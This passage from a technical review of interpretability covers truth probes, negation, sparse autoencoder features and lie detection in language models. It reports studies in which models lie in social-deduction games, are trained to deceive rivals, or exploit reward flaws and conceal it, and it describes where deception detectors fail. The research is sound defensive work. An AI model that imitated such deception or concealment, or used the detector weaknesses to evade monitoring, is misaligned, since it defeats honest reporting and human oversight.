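The derivation makes several simplifying assumptions. It treats features as orthogonal, but features in superposition are not. If *v*_a and *v*_ab overlap, the score in the other context is still exactly 1 − *s*², because the cross terms cancel, but the score in the training context changes. If *v*_b overlaps with the probe, each context also shifts all its scores by a constant, as fiction did in the earlier example. Real noise is not equal in all directions, so logistic regression would not weight *v*_a and *v*_ab in the proportion derived here. The most important assumption is that *v*_a exists. If the activation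 contained only the product term, no linear probe would work in both contexts, whatever its training data.

### Exclusive-or features in LLaMA-2-13B

In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks tested whether language models contain such product features. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that a model that linearly represents two features might also linearly represent their exclusive-or, even when the exclusive-or had no obvious use to the model. Marks thought this was absurd and ran the experiment expecting to refute it.

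He used simple, unambiguously true or false statements from a collection of datasets he had built with Max Tegmark. One set has about 1,500 statements that place a city in a country ("The city of Paris is in France"), and a second set of about the same size contains negated versions. Another set joins two such claims with "and". Many of the world's large cities are in China, so Marks and Tegmark had to arrange the datasets to stop a probe from treating the word "China" as a sign of truth. They had used the collection to argue that models represent truth linearly, and their probes transferred across topics and sentence structures.

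For the new experiment, Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the city statements and their negations and "Bob:" in front of the rest. This gave three features: the speaker, the presence of "not", and truth. He recorded the layer-14 activations of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B at the full stop ending each sentence and trained linear probes on 80% of them.

The probes read exclusive-ors with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case Marks tried. One was the exclusive-or of "the speaker is Alice" and "the sentence contains 'not'", which has no obvious use. The probes could still read it after Marks subtracted the negated statements' average activation from the negated statements and the affirmative statements' average from the affirmative ones, which makes "not" itself unreadable.

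As a control, he shuffled the model's weights within each parameter and repeated the test. Probes could still detect the speaker and the presence of "not", since each word still had a consistent embedding, but their accuracy on the exclusive-or of the two no longer exceeded 75%. A probe can reach 75% by detecting "or" instead, which gives the wrong answer only when both features are present. The exclusive-or therefore depended on what the model learned in training, and was not just a by-product of passing features through a large random network.

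Marks worried that probes would then fail whenever any feature that was constant in training changed. If truth and its exclusive-or with that feature are equally strong, *s* is 1 and the probe's accuracy falls to chance after the change. But a truth probe he trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's. Transfer from affirmative to negated statements was much worse.

### Replies and attempts to replicate

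Shah answered that basic features are more salient than combinations of them, meaning that activations vary more along the basic features' directions. If truth is twice as strong as the product, *s* is 0.5, and the probe still ranks statements correctly in the new context, but by a smaller margin. Marks's own plots gave some support for this difference in salience. Differences in speaker and negation appeared among the three directions along which the activations varied most, but their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth.

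A probe can also read an exclusive-or perfectly without the exclusive-or doing much harm to transfer, because reading it depends on the size of *s* relative to the noise in that direction, while transfer depends on the size of *s* relative to 1. At *s* = 0.1, the truth score falls only from 1.01 to 0.99 when the context changes, even if a separate probe can read the product without error.

Marks worried most about combinations of many features. Suppose ten context features are constant in training, each has its own product with truth, and each product has *s*² = 0.1. Truth then scores 2 in training, 1.8 after one of the ten has changed, 1 after five and 0 after all ten. This gradual decline is closer to what researchers usually find. But if the model represented every combination of truth with any subset of the ten equally strongly, a change in one feature would reverse half the terms and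 immediately reduce the score to zero. Shah expected combinations of three or more features to be rare, either because they are less likely to arise by accident or because they are less useful to the model.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that the model may compute each feature slightly differently when the other is present, rather than computing exclusive-ors as such. For example, an attention head has a limited amount of attention to distribute, so a head that carries information about both features contributes less to the first when the second is also present. In the notation above, the direction for truth would be *v*_a + *s* *v*_ab in one context and *v*_a − *s* *v*_ab in the other. A probe can read the exclusive-or from this difference even if it is small, as long as it is systematic. On this account, *s* should usually be small.

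Attempts to reproduce the result had mixed outcomes. One researcher used an internal model and Amazon reviews labelled by sentiment, again with Alice or Bob in front. Probes read the speaker and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but their exclusive-or with at most 75%. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, another group got above 75% on the exclusive-or only at the last layer and at one stage of training. Small random networks showed no exclusive-or unless the input contained many copies of each feature. Marks's datasets were also so small that splitting them into training and test data introduced dependencies, which pushed some of his accuracies far below 50%. This didn't happen when he used 10,000 inputs of another kind. The evidence that arbitrary exclusive-ors are readable is suggestive, but it comes from informal experiments on a few models. The failure of transfer across negation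 has been studied much more thoroughly.

### A general truth direction and one that depends on negation

Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that truth probes fail on negated statements. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the probes were probably learning "some other feature that correlates well with truth on the training sets". It accepts the concern but argues that this does not make probing useless, because a successful probe still shows that the activations carry information correlated with truth.

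Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. Along the general truth direction, *t*_G, true and false statements separate the same way whether or not they are negated. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, *t*_P, negation reverses their order. They found both directions in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. If *b* is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, *t*_G corresponds to *v*_a and *t*_P to *s* *v*_ab. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum of the two directions.

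For negation, the product feature *ab* has a natural meaning. It records whether the city is in the country, regardless of what the sentence claims. It is −1 for "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", which is true and negated. It is 1 for both "The city of Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. Unlike the exclusive-or of speaker and negation, this feature is useful to a model, which must determine whether the city is in the country before it can work out how "not" affects the truth of the sentence.

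Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector based on this account, called TTPD (training of truth and polarity direction). *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the algorithm. Each training statement has a truth label and a polarity label, each coded as 1 or −1. A least-squares regression on the truth labels gives a truth direction, and a logistic regression on the polarity labels gives a polarity direction. The classifier projects an activation onto both directions and applies the logistic function to a weighted sum of the two projections.

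The polarity direction in this algorithm distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, so it corresponds to *v*_b and not to *t*_P. By reading this direction, the classifier can correct for a constant that negation adds to every score. It can't undo an interaction this way, because a weighted sum of two linear readings is itself a single linear reading. Training on both affirmative and negated statements removes the interaction.

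According to the conference abstract, the detector identified simple lies with 95% accuracy and more complex, realistic ones with 82%, beating a previous approach by 12 and 11 points. An online summary of *Truth is Universal* by Bürger gives 94% for simple statements and 95% for realistic scenarios in which the model itself produced the lies. In that summary, logistic regression reached 79% on the realistic scenarios and Contrast Consistent Search reached 73%. Contrast Consistent Search is an unsupervised method that looks for a direction on which a statement and its negation get opposite answers. The two figures for the detector's accuracy on realistic lies differ too much for either to be a precise estimate of how well it would do elsewhere.

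One reader of the summary asked whether *t*_G might be a mixture, such as one that includes the exclusive-or of truth and "the text is in French". Bürger agreed that the experiments could not rule this out, but pointed out that the direction had transferred to new topics, new types of statement, realistic conversations and sentences that did not end in a full stop. The derivation also allows for such a mixture, because balancing the training data for negation removes the product of truth and negation but leaves the products of truth with any feature that stayed constant.

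Levinstein and Herrmann's results also pose a problem for this account. Their probes did badly on negated statements even when the training data included the affirmative version of each statement and other negated statements. If the model had a strong general truth direction, this training should have brought the probes closer to it. Later studies suggest that whether such a direction exists depends on the model and the layer.

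### Differences between models and layers

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the same facts in negated form, for six topics including cities, inventors and chemical symbols. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. In the derivation, transfer succeeds whenever *s* is below 1, so the product of truth and negation seems weaker relative to truth in more capable models. However, a probe with an AUROC only slightly above 0.5 would count as a success but still be useless.

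Bao and colleagues also trained probes on affirmative and negated statements together. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes also worked on claims joined by "and" or "or" and on exam and quiz questions. TTPD did no better there than simpler methods and scored about the same as a difference-of-means probe. The derivation predicts this, because the difference of means already removes the interaction when the data are balanced. Like Marks, they also tested a network with random weights, where their probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model.

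Whether a truth probe transfers to negated statements can depend as much on the layer as on the model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated those statements almost perfectly. On the negated statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, but those from the middle layers onwards transferred well.

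They also measured how much of the variance related to truth lay along each of the two directions. The ratio of the two shares plays roughly the role of *s*²:

| Layer | Share along *t*_P | Share along *t*_G | Ratio | Transfer predicted by the derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 | about 3.8 | reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | about 1 | chance |
| 16 and later | falling | larger | below 1 | correct ranking |

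Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure Bürger and colleagues reported at layer 12 is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. They describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity. That can't be quite right, because polarity was constant in the training data and so could not have separated true statements from false ones. A probe that detects whether the city and country match would separate them, and it would also classify negated statements backwards. The change across layers would then show the model combining this match with "not" to work out whether the statement is true.

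The feature that stays constant in training can also be an instruction instead of negation. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements inside a prompt asking whether they were correct. For simple facts, the two probes were almost perpendicular. In the derivation, the cosine between the probes from the two contexts is (1 − *s*²)/(1 + *s*²), so a cosine of 0 implies *s* = 1 and chance accuracy on transfer. In the experiment, transfer dropped sharply at only some layers. The angle between two probes is therefore only a rough guide to transfer in real activations, which vary far more in some directions than in others. Even a meaningless sentence before the statement changed the probe's direction, though less than the question did.

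In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested the two-by-two design directly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Each fact appeared in four forms: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, and negated and false. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, which corresponds to *s* ≈ 1.56.

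If the noise were equal in both contexts, an AUROC of 0.981 and this cosine would imply an AUROC of about 0.19 on negated statements. This simple model correctly predicts the reversal but underestimates its size. The average of the two truth directions, which estimates *t*_G, had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements.

Vicidomini also took pairs of true and false sentences of both polarities and looked for the direction along which the differences within pairs were largest. The method used no polarity labels, but the direction it found had a cosine of 0.959 with *t*_P and only 0.157 with *t*_G. This is consistent with the derivation, in which the differences within pairs are ±2(*v*_a + *s* *v*_ab) for affirmative pairs and ±2(*v*_a − *s* *v*_ab) for negated ones. Over a balanced set, they vary *s*² times as much along *v*_ab as along *v*_a. When *s* is above 1, an unsupervised search for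 the strongest truth-related direction therefore finds *v*_ab, along which the difference between true and false sentences reverses under negation.

When a model answers badly about negated statements, its activations may still carry the right answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models, which are trained only to predict text, and in versions trained further to act as assistants. Probes could read the truth of the statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information when answering about negated statements. The further training corrected those answers.

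### Fixed meanings and a reversed probe

The probe can fail even if every feature keeps the same meaning in every sentence. In the city statements, *a* always means that the sentence is true, *b* that it is affirmative, and *ab* that the city is in the country. The activation is a sum of three directions, one for each feature, so it is decomposable once the list of features includes the match between city and country. The probe fails because its training data never separated truth from this match. This is an ordinary confound, but it is unusually hard to notice because the feature responsible for it, negation, did not vary in the training data and so could not correlate with anything.

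Comparing true and false statements in two contexts is therefore necessary to show that decomposability has failed, but it isn't sufficient. A reversal between the contexts could mean that the model has no general truth direction, or that it has one and also a stronger product feature. Training a second probe on both contexts and testing it on new facts in each can tell these cases apart. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction that combined both polarities ranked negated statements correctly 95% of the time, so the model did have a general truth direction for these facts, which the probe trained on affirmative statements had missed.

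## Sparse autoencoder features whose effects change with context

A direction in a model's activations encodes something and also affects the model's output through later layers. Researchers label a sparse autoencoder feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so the label usually describes only what the feature encodes. Using a feature labelled "deception" to detect lies relies on that label, and suppressing the feature to make a model honest also assumes that its effect is the same in every conversation.

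### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates several claims that researchers tend to conflate. He accepts the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis but doubts the strong form, in which nearly every feature is a direction. He adds that work on SAEs often also assumes monosemanticity, meaning that each direction stands for a concept people can understand in isolation. If monosemanticity and the strong form were both true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe a model completely, and a safety team could check whether each feature in it was dangerous. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and uses SAEs himself, objects to this plan.

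One of his arguments is that an SAE with a large dictionary can learn directions for combinations of features that the model represents separately. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with six features, three for colour and three for shape. A large enough SAE could instead learn nine directions, one for each combination, such as red circles. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, but the larger one needs only one active feature per coloured shape and the smaller one needs two, so training for sparsity favours the larger one. In the extreme case, an SAE could learn a separate direction for every data point. An SAE feature for a narrow kind of lie is therefore weak evidence that the model itself treats that kind separately.

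He also argues from his own experiments with small Pythia models. While studying how they make a verb agree with its noun across a relative clause, he found SAE features that carried the noun's number, singular or plural. Judging by the texts that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset, many of these features seemed to stand for something narrower. He denies that they have this narrower meaning when the model is working out agreement. Paraphrasing Wittgenstein, he argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and he sees no reason to expect this use to be the same everywhere. Some features, such as a variable that counts the steps of an internal procedure, may not match anything in the text.

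Lewis Smith's last argument is that a system can follow a rule or pursue a goal without representing it anywhere. A chess program may choose a move because a search 200 moves deep favoured it, without any part of the program containing the reason. Many animals act in ways that spread their genes without representing that aim. Smith suggests that deceptiveness could likewise be a pattern in a model's behaviour with no feature behind it, though he does not argue that it is. He thinks searching for features may work well for finding examples of bad behaviour but cannot guarantee that there is none.

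### The case for fixed meanings

The discussion below the essay gives two examples of directions with robust effects: the Golden Gate Bridge feature and a direction that controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. One commenter gave a general reason to expect such directions. If a network has to make a decision at some layer, a boundary separates the activations that lead to one outcome from those that lead to the other, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary represents the decision.

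*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. To find the tokens each feature would promote if it reached the output unchanged, Liu and Deng multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that turns a model's final activation into next-token scores. In Google's Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". The exact share depends on thresholds they set by inspection.

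Liu and Deng then set 100 such features per layer to zero in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured how much the score of each feature's top token changed. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of the same strength active at the same position. These features do what their directions suggest, but they were each tested only on the prompt that activated them most, so the experiment cannot show whether their effects stay the same across contexts.

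A feature's label can also fail to describe its effect even if the effect never changes. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write and test separate descriptions of what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. In their running example, text about cats activates a feature that promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features that had reliable descriptions of both kinds. Most of those features came from Gemma-2-2B, and other language models did much of the judging. A feature that maps cats to affection could still do so in every context, so this result is more about how researchers label features than whether the features are stable.

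### Removing one feature in many contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested stability directly with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They take a prompt in which a feature is active, encode the activation at layer 12 into a list of feature values *z*, and decode it again. Next, they set the value of feature *j* to zero and decode a second time. They run the rest of the model from each version and subtract the resulting logits, the scores that the model gives to every possible next token:

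Δⱼ(*c*) = φ_c(*D*(*z* − *z*ⱼ*e*ⱼ)) − φ_c(*D*(*z*))

Here *D* is the decoder, *e*ⱼ is the vector with 1 in position *j* and 0 elsewhere, and φ_c is the rest of the model in context *c*. The comparison starts from the decoded activation rather than the original because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the reconstruction error would otherwise be mixed with the effect of removing the feature.

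Removing the feature at layer 12 always subtracts *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ, where *d*ⱼ is the feature's direction in the dictionary, so only the size of this change varies between contexts. If the effect on the logits changes direction between contexts, the later layers must cause the difference.

Hoang and colleagues repeat the removal in up to 64 contexts per feature, scale each change in the logits to length 1, and classify the shape of the resulting cloud. A cloud counts as a single direction if the average cosine between its members is at least 0.80. If it fails this test, they check whether the changes lie on one line but point both ways, and whether the changes form a few tight clusters. They then look for a subspace of two to eight dimensions that contains nearly all the changes, and finally for an average direction with low-dimensional variation around it. Clouds that pass none of these tests may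 still get a looser description, such as "diffuse". They assign no shape to features with fewer than eight usable contexts.

The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features. A ReLU SAE can have any number of active features, but training penalizes them. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest values. A Matryoshka SAE applies a similar limit across a batch of inputs and trains nested dictionaries, so that a small set of features has to give a usable reconstruction on its own.

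Hoang and colleagues expected the results to depend on a feature's role. They call a feature value-like if it is tied to stable information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the context supplies, such as copying an earlier word. Five tasks provided the features:

| Task | What the model has to do | Type of feature |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | Find an earlier run of random words and repeat the word that came after it | pointer-like |
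| Word Content | Spot trigger words in a list and give the label that the prompt assigns to them | pointer-like |
| PrOntoQA | Apply rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin" | pointer-like |
| Token Translation | Translate a word after seeing several examples | mixed |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | value-like |

For the value-like group, a search procedure picked features that could change the country the model assigned to a city without changing other attributes, such as its language. For the four other tasks, Hoang and colleagues kept features active in at least 90% of all examples and applied a similar requirement within groups of related prompts. These features mattered to performance. On Word Content, removing nine of the TopK SAE's selected features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other comparable features left it at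 93.6% on average.

The shares below come from the counts for each shape. The pointer-like column combines the three SAEs and all four tasks, including the mixed translation task, and counts a feature once for each task it was selected for. The value-like columns leave out the 45% of selected features that had too few usable contexts.

| Shape of the effects | Pointer-like (239) | Value-like, ReLU (7,715) | Value-like, TopK (1,167) | Value-like, Matryoshka (1,750) |
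|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Low-dimensional subspace | 1.3% | 10.3% | 21.9% | 20.7% |
| Average direction with low-dimensional variation | 0% | 3.6% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| Two-way line, clusters or loosely one-dimensional | 0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Diffuse or high-dimensional | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| No shape supported | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

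Single directions were rare everywhere; among value-like features, only 25 of 10,632 had one. But the test is strict. If the average cosine were 0.5, about half of each change's squared length would still lie along a shared direction, and steering might work reasonably well on average. The counts don't show how many features fall just short of the threshold.

The two types differ most clearly among features that received a shape. Of the pointer-like ones, 74 out of 80 were diffuse, compared with 38 to 63% of the value-like ones, depending on the SAE. This difference follows partly from how Hoang and colleagues chose the features. A feature that is active in 90% of copying prompts is active while the model copies many different words, so if it helps the model produce the right word, its effect on the logits has to vary. The bottom row also limits what the study can establish, because "no shape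 supported" means that the tests were inconclusive, not that the effects were scattered.

### Varying effects with a fixed meaning

Suppose a feature has the value 1 when the model should copy an earlier word, and a later layer then raises that word's logit. Removing the feature lowers the logit of "apple" in one prompt and of "car" in another. These two changes are perpendicular, and the changes for a hundred different words would span a hundred dimensions, even though the feature means "copy the earlier word" every time.

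For small changes, this can be written as

Δⱼ(*c*) ≈ −*z*ⱼ *J*_c *d*ⱼ

where *J*_c is a matrix that describes how the logits respond to small changes at layer 12 in context *c*. The direction *d*ⱼ is the same in every context. *J*_c varies because later layers are nonlinear and because attention brings in information from other words. A varying effect therefore shows that the rest of the model uses the feature differently, while what the feature encodes may stay the same. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that diffuse effects on the logits may start as a simple change near layer 12, and suggest repeating the measurement at successive layers to see where they spread out.

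A probe at layer 12 computes *w*·*x* without using *J*_c, so a feature with diffuse effects can still be a good basis for detection. The results are a more direct problem for steering, which depends on *J*_c.

A feature can have the same effect in every context without having the same meaning. For example, a feature might promote the word "no" whenever it is active, but whether "no" is a lie depends on the question.

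Lewis Smith argues that a feature's meaning is its use. On this view, whether the meaning changes with context depends on how one describes the use. The copying feature raises the logit of "apple" in only some contexts, but it makes the model copy the earlier word in all of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly described the word "good" in a way that holds across contexts. Since the same effects can be described either way, researchers have to look at when a feature is active to find out whether it encodes different things in different contexts.

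### Whether "deception" features are active during lies

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, tested this in a text version of the party game of that name. Two of the seven players are impostors who try to kill the others without being found out, and the game periodically stops for a discussion and a vote. The models received only the rules, with no examples of how to deceive. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso took SAEs from the interpretability company Goodfire and selected the features that best separated answers to factual questions under two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be dishonest. They then measured how well each feature separated impostors from the other players:

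| Automatic label, shortened | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation or fraud | 0.675 |
| Deceptive claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| The assistant explains that it cannot deceive | 0.526 |
| Four features for factual information, transparency, humility and encouraging honesty | 0.500 each |
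| Contexts involving deception or lying | 0.182 |

All ten labels sound relevant, but only two of the features worked well. A feature that is never active would get an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The last feature ranked players in the wrong order. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond to people analysing deception instead of committing it. That would make sense in this game, because honest players spend the meetings working out who is lying. In that case, the feature's meaning could be stable, and it would be a mistake to expect a feature for the topic of deception to detect liars.

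Even the best result needs some caution because the AUROC was for a player's role, and impostors differ from other players in their instructions and available actions as well as their honesty. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso say that their detectors might be picking up on the role.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found less activity in deception-related features. In its game, the model secretly leads one faction, and the other players demand to know its allegiance just before a decisive vote. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once. In Gemma 2, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The paper describes its findings as preliminary, and the number of trials per model ranged from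 2 to 30. The prompt also told the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the lies were moves in a game and may differ from lies told to a user.

A feature that is active during deception might be responding to words that often accompany deception. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for this problem with features that seemed to represent reasoning. They inserted a few words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45 to 90% of the candidate features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Their theoretical explanation is that training for sparsity can preserve a simple, stable cue and discard the more varied activity that goes with the behaviour itself. The equivalent test for deception would insert words such as "secret" or "pretend" into honest replies.

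A probe that uses many features at once doesn't depend on the label of any single feature. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained probes for several kinds of lies on Gemma-2-27B, using either the full activations or the SAE features at a layer two thirds of the way through the model. Probes on the SAE features generally did as well as probes on the full activations, or slightly worse. The main exception was the "harm-pressure" setting, in which an honest answer could help someone do harm. SAE features improved some of the probes there, possibly by separating deception from signals related to safety. The SAE therefore seems to preserve most of the information about lying, but usually doesn't make lying easier to detect.

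DeLeeuw and colleagues also reported that unlabelled features separated a model's responses to 149 insider-trading prompts. They compared responses that made the trade with responses that refused, and the features that differed most had labels about securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. The separation therefore looks like a difference in subject matter more than in honesty.

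*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* examined a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal this. The 43 features also separated concealment from confession in independently released datasets. This replication matters because, among tens of thousands of features, some will always separate two small sets of texts by chance. The difference appeared only in the model's own replies and disappeared when the analysis averaged over the whole conversation. Some of the features came from the training, while others were ordinary language patterns that the training had strengthened.

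### Steering with "deception" features

The strongest evidence for a general honesty mechanism among SAE features comes from Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They told Llama-3.3-70B to focus on its own act of focusing, then asked it to say honestly whether it was conscious at that moment. During each exchange, they suppressed or amplified two to four features together, all with labels about deception or role-play. Over 50 trials in each condition, the model said it was conscious in 96% of trials with the features suppressed and 16% with them amplified.

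Berg and colleagues then applied the same changes while the model answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Truthfulness averaged 0.44 when the features were suppressed and 0.20 when they were amplified, and it was higher with suppression in 28 of 29 categories. They also tried prompts about violence, self-harm and other restricted subjects and found little systematic change, which is evidence against the idea that the features simply control how far the model follows its safety training. They suggest that the features may belong to a general honesty axis.

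That interpretation goes further than the results support. The gap on TruthfulQA is between suppression and amplification, so it could arise because amplification makes the model's answers worse in general. A model can also repeat a misconception without lying. Nobody knows the correct answer to the question about consciousness, so the experiment can't show which of the two replies was honest.

The effect also depended heavily on context. When Berg and colleagues suppressed or amplified the same features after three other prompts, one of which asked for ideas about consciousness, the model never claimed to have experiences.

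Other attempts to steer honesty have failed. DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama-3.3-70B, up and down as far as the controls allowed, and the model still lied about its faction. One of these features had the same label, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", as a feature Berg and colleagues used. Steering did work for topics. For example, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso steered impostors with their best features and found that small changes had no visible effect, while large ones made the model hallucinate.

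A feature could produce these results even if its effect on the logits were the same in every context. Suppose that suppressing a feature always adds 2 to the logit of "yes" relative to "no", and amplifying it always subtracts 2. If the model starts out undecided, the probability of "yes" is 88% with suppression and 12% with amplification. If the logit of "yes" starts 10 below that of "no", the probability stays below 0.1% either way. A model that has been told to win by any means, and can win only by lying, may be similarly far from changing its answer. Measuring the change in the logits in each setting, as Hoang and colleagues do, would distinguish a feature whose effect varies from one whose effect is constant but often too small to change the reply.

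## Telling truth apart from the expected answer

Negation makes a truth probe unreliable when the training data never varies it. The same problem can arise when the expected answer is always the true one. Researchers usually train truth probes on tasks where the model should answer truthfully, so the training data cannot determine whether the probe detects truth or the expected answer. If they then apply the probe to a model that should lie, it may rank true answers below false ones. This can look as if the model had hidden or discarded information about which answers are true.

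In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic error when it named Bob. In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. A probe trained on Alice's prompts might track either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output, because the two match, but they differ on Bob's prompts. When tested on Bob's prompts, the probes usually still tracked the correct answer in middle layers but sometimes tracked the output in later ones. The later layers still contained the correct answer, since probes trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862 at the final layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's.

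### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that makes the ambiguity exact. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The user's message also sets a code for the reply, for instance L for 0 and K for 1, and the code changes at random from trial to trial. Two trials that differ only in the word "ally" or "rival" have these labels:

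| Label | What it records | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | the bit the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | the letter that stands for that bit | K | L |
| Actual answer | the bit the model reports | depends on the model | depends on the model |

The probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its reply. Without the random code, the prescribed answer would always be the digit the model was about to print, so a probe for one would also detect the other.

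Some models played the game because a system prompt told them to lie to rivals. Others were trained to play it with reinforcement learning, which gave 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for lying to a rival, and deducted 1 for lying to an ally and 2 for telling a rival the truth. If half the users are rivals, playing correctly earns 1.25 points on average, always lying earns 0.25, and always telling the truth loses 0.5. Of four models trained with these rewards on the version with the code, only Gemma-2-9B learned to tell allies the truth and lie to rivals. Qwen2.5-14B learned to do so after Jayabahu changed the rewards so that always lying lost points.

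### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

On ally trials, truth and the prescribed answer match. A probe trained on those trials to predict truth therefore gets the same activations and labels as one trained to predict the prescribed answer. The two probes end up with the same *w* and *b*, so each rival trial gets the same score *S* from both.

On rival trials, the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0. Leaving ties aside, the two AUROCs are

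AUROC for truth = P(*S* is higher when the bit is 1 than when it is 0)

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(*S* is higher when the bit is 0 than when it is 1)

In each pair, either the trial with bit 1 scores higher or the trial with bit 0 does, so the AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer sum to 1. Ties count as half in each, which leaves the sum unchanged. Suppose two rival trials with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.9, and two with bit 0 score 0.5 and 1.4. The trial with bit 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs, 0.9 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

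On rival trials, the labels guarantee that a probe's score as a truth detector and its score as a detector of the prescribed answer add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.006 on the first therefore scores 0.994 on the second. Jayabahu found this sum in 751 combinations of experiment and layer, but that only checks the code.

### Training on both roles

The remedy is the one that works for negation: train on both contexts. For each model, Jayabahu recorded 1,000 trials and trained one logistic regression on about 350 ally trials and another on 700 trials from both roles, always with truth as the label. Both probes then ranked the same 150 or so unseen rival trials. At the final layer, the AUROCs for truth were:

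| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Ally-trained probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained with changed rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with a larger step or batch size | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
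| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The mixed probe was trained on twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not compare the probes using equal numbers of training examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the extra data.

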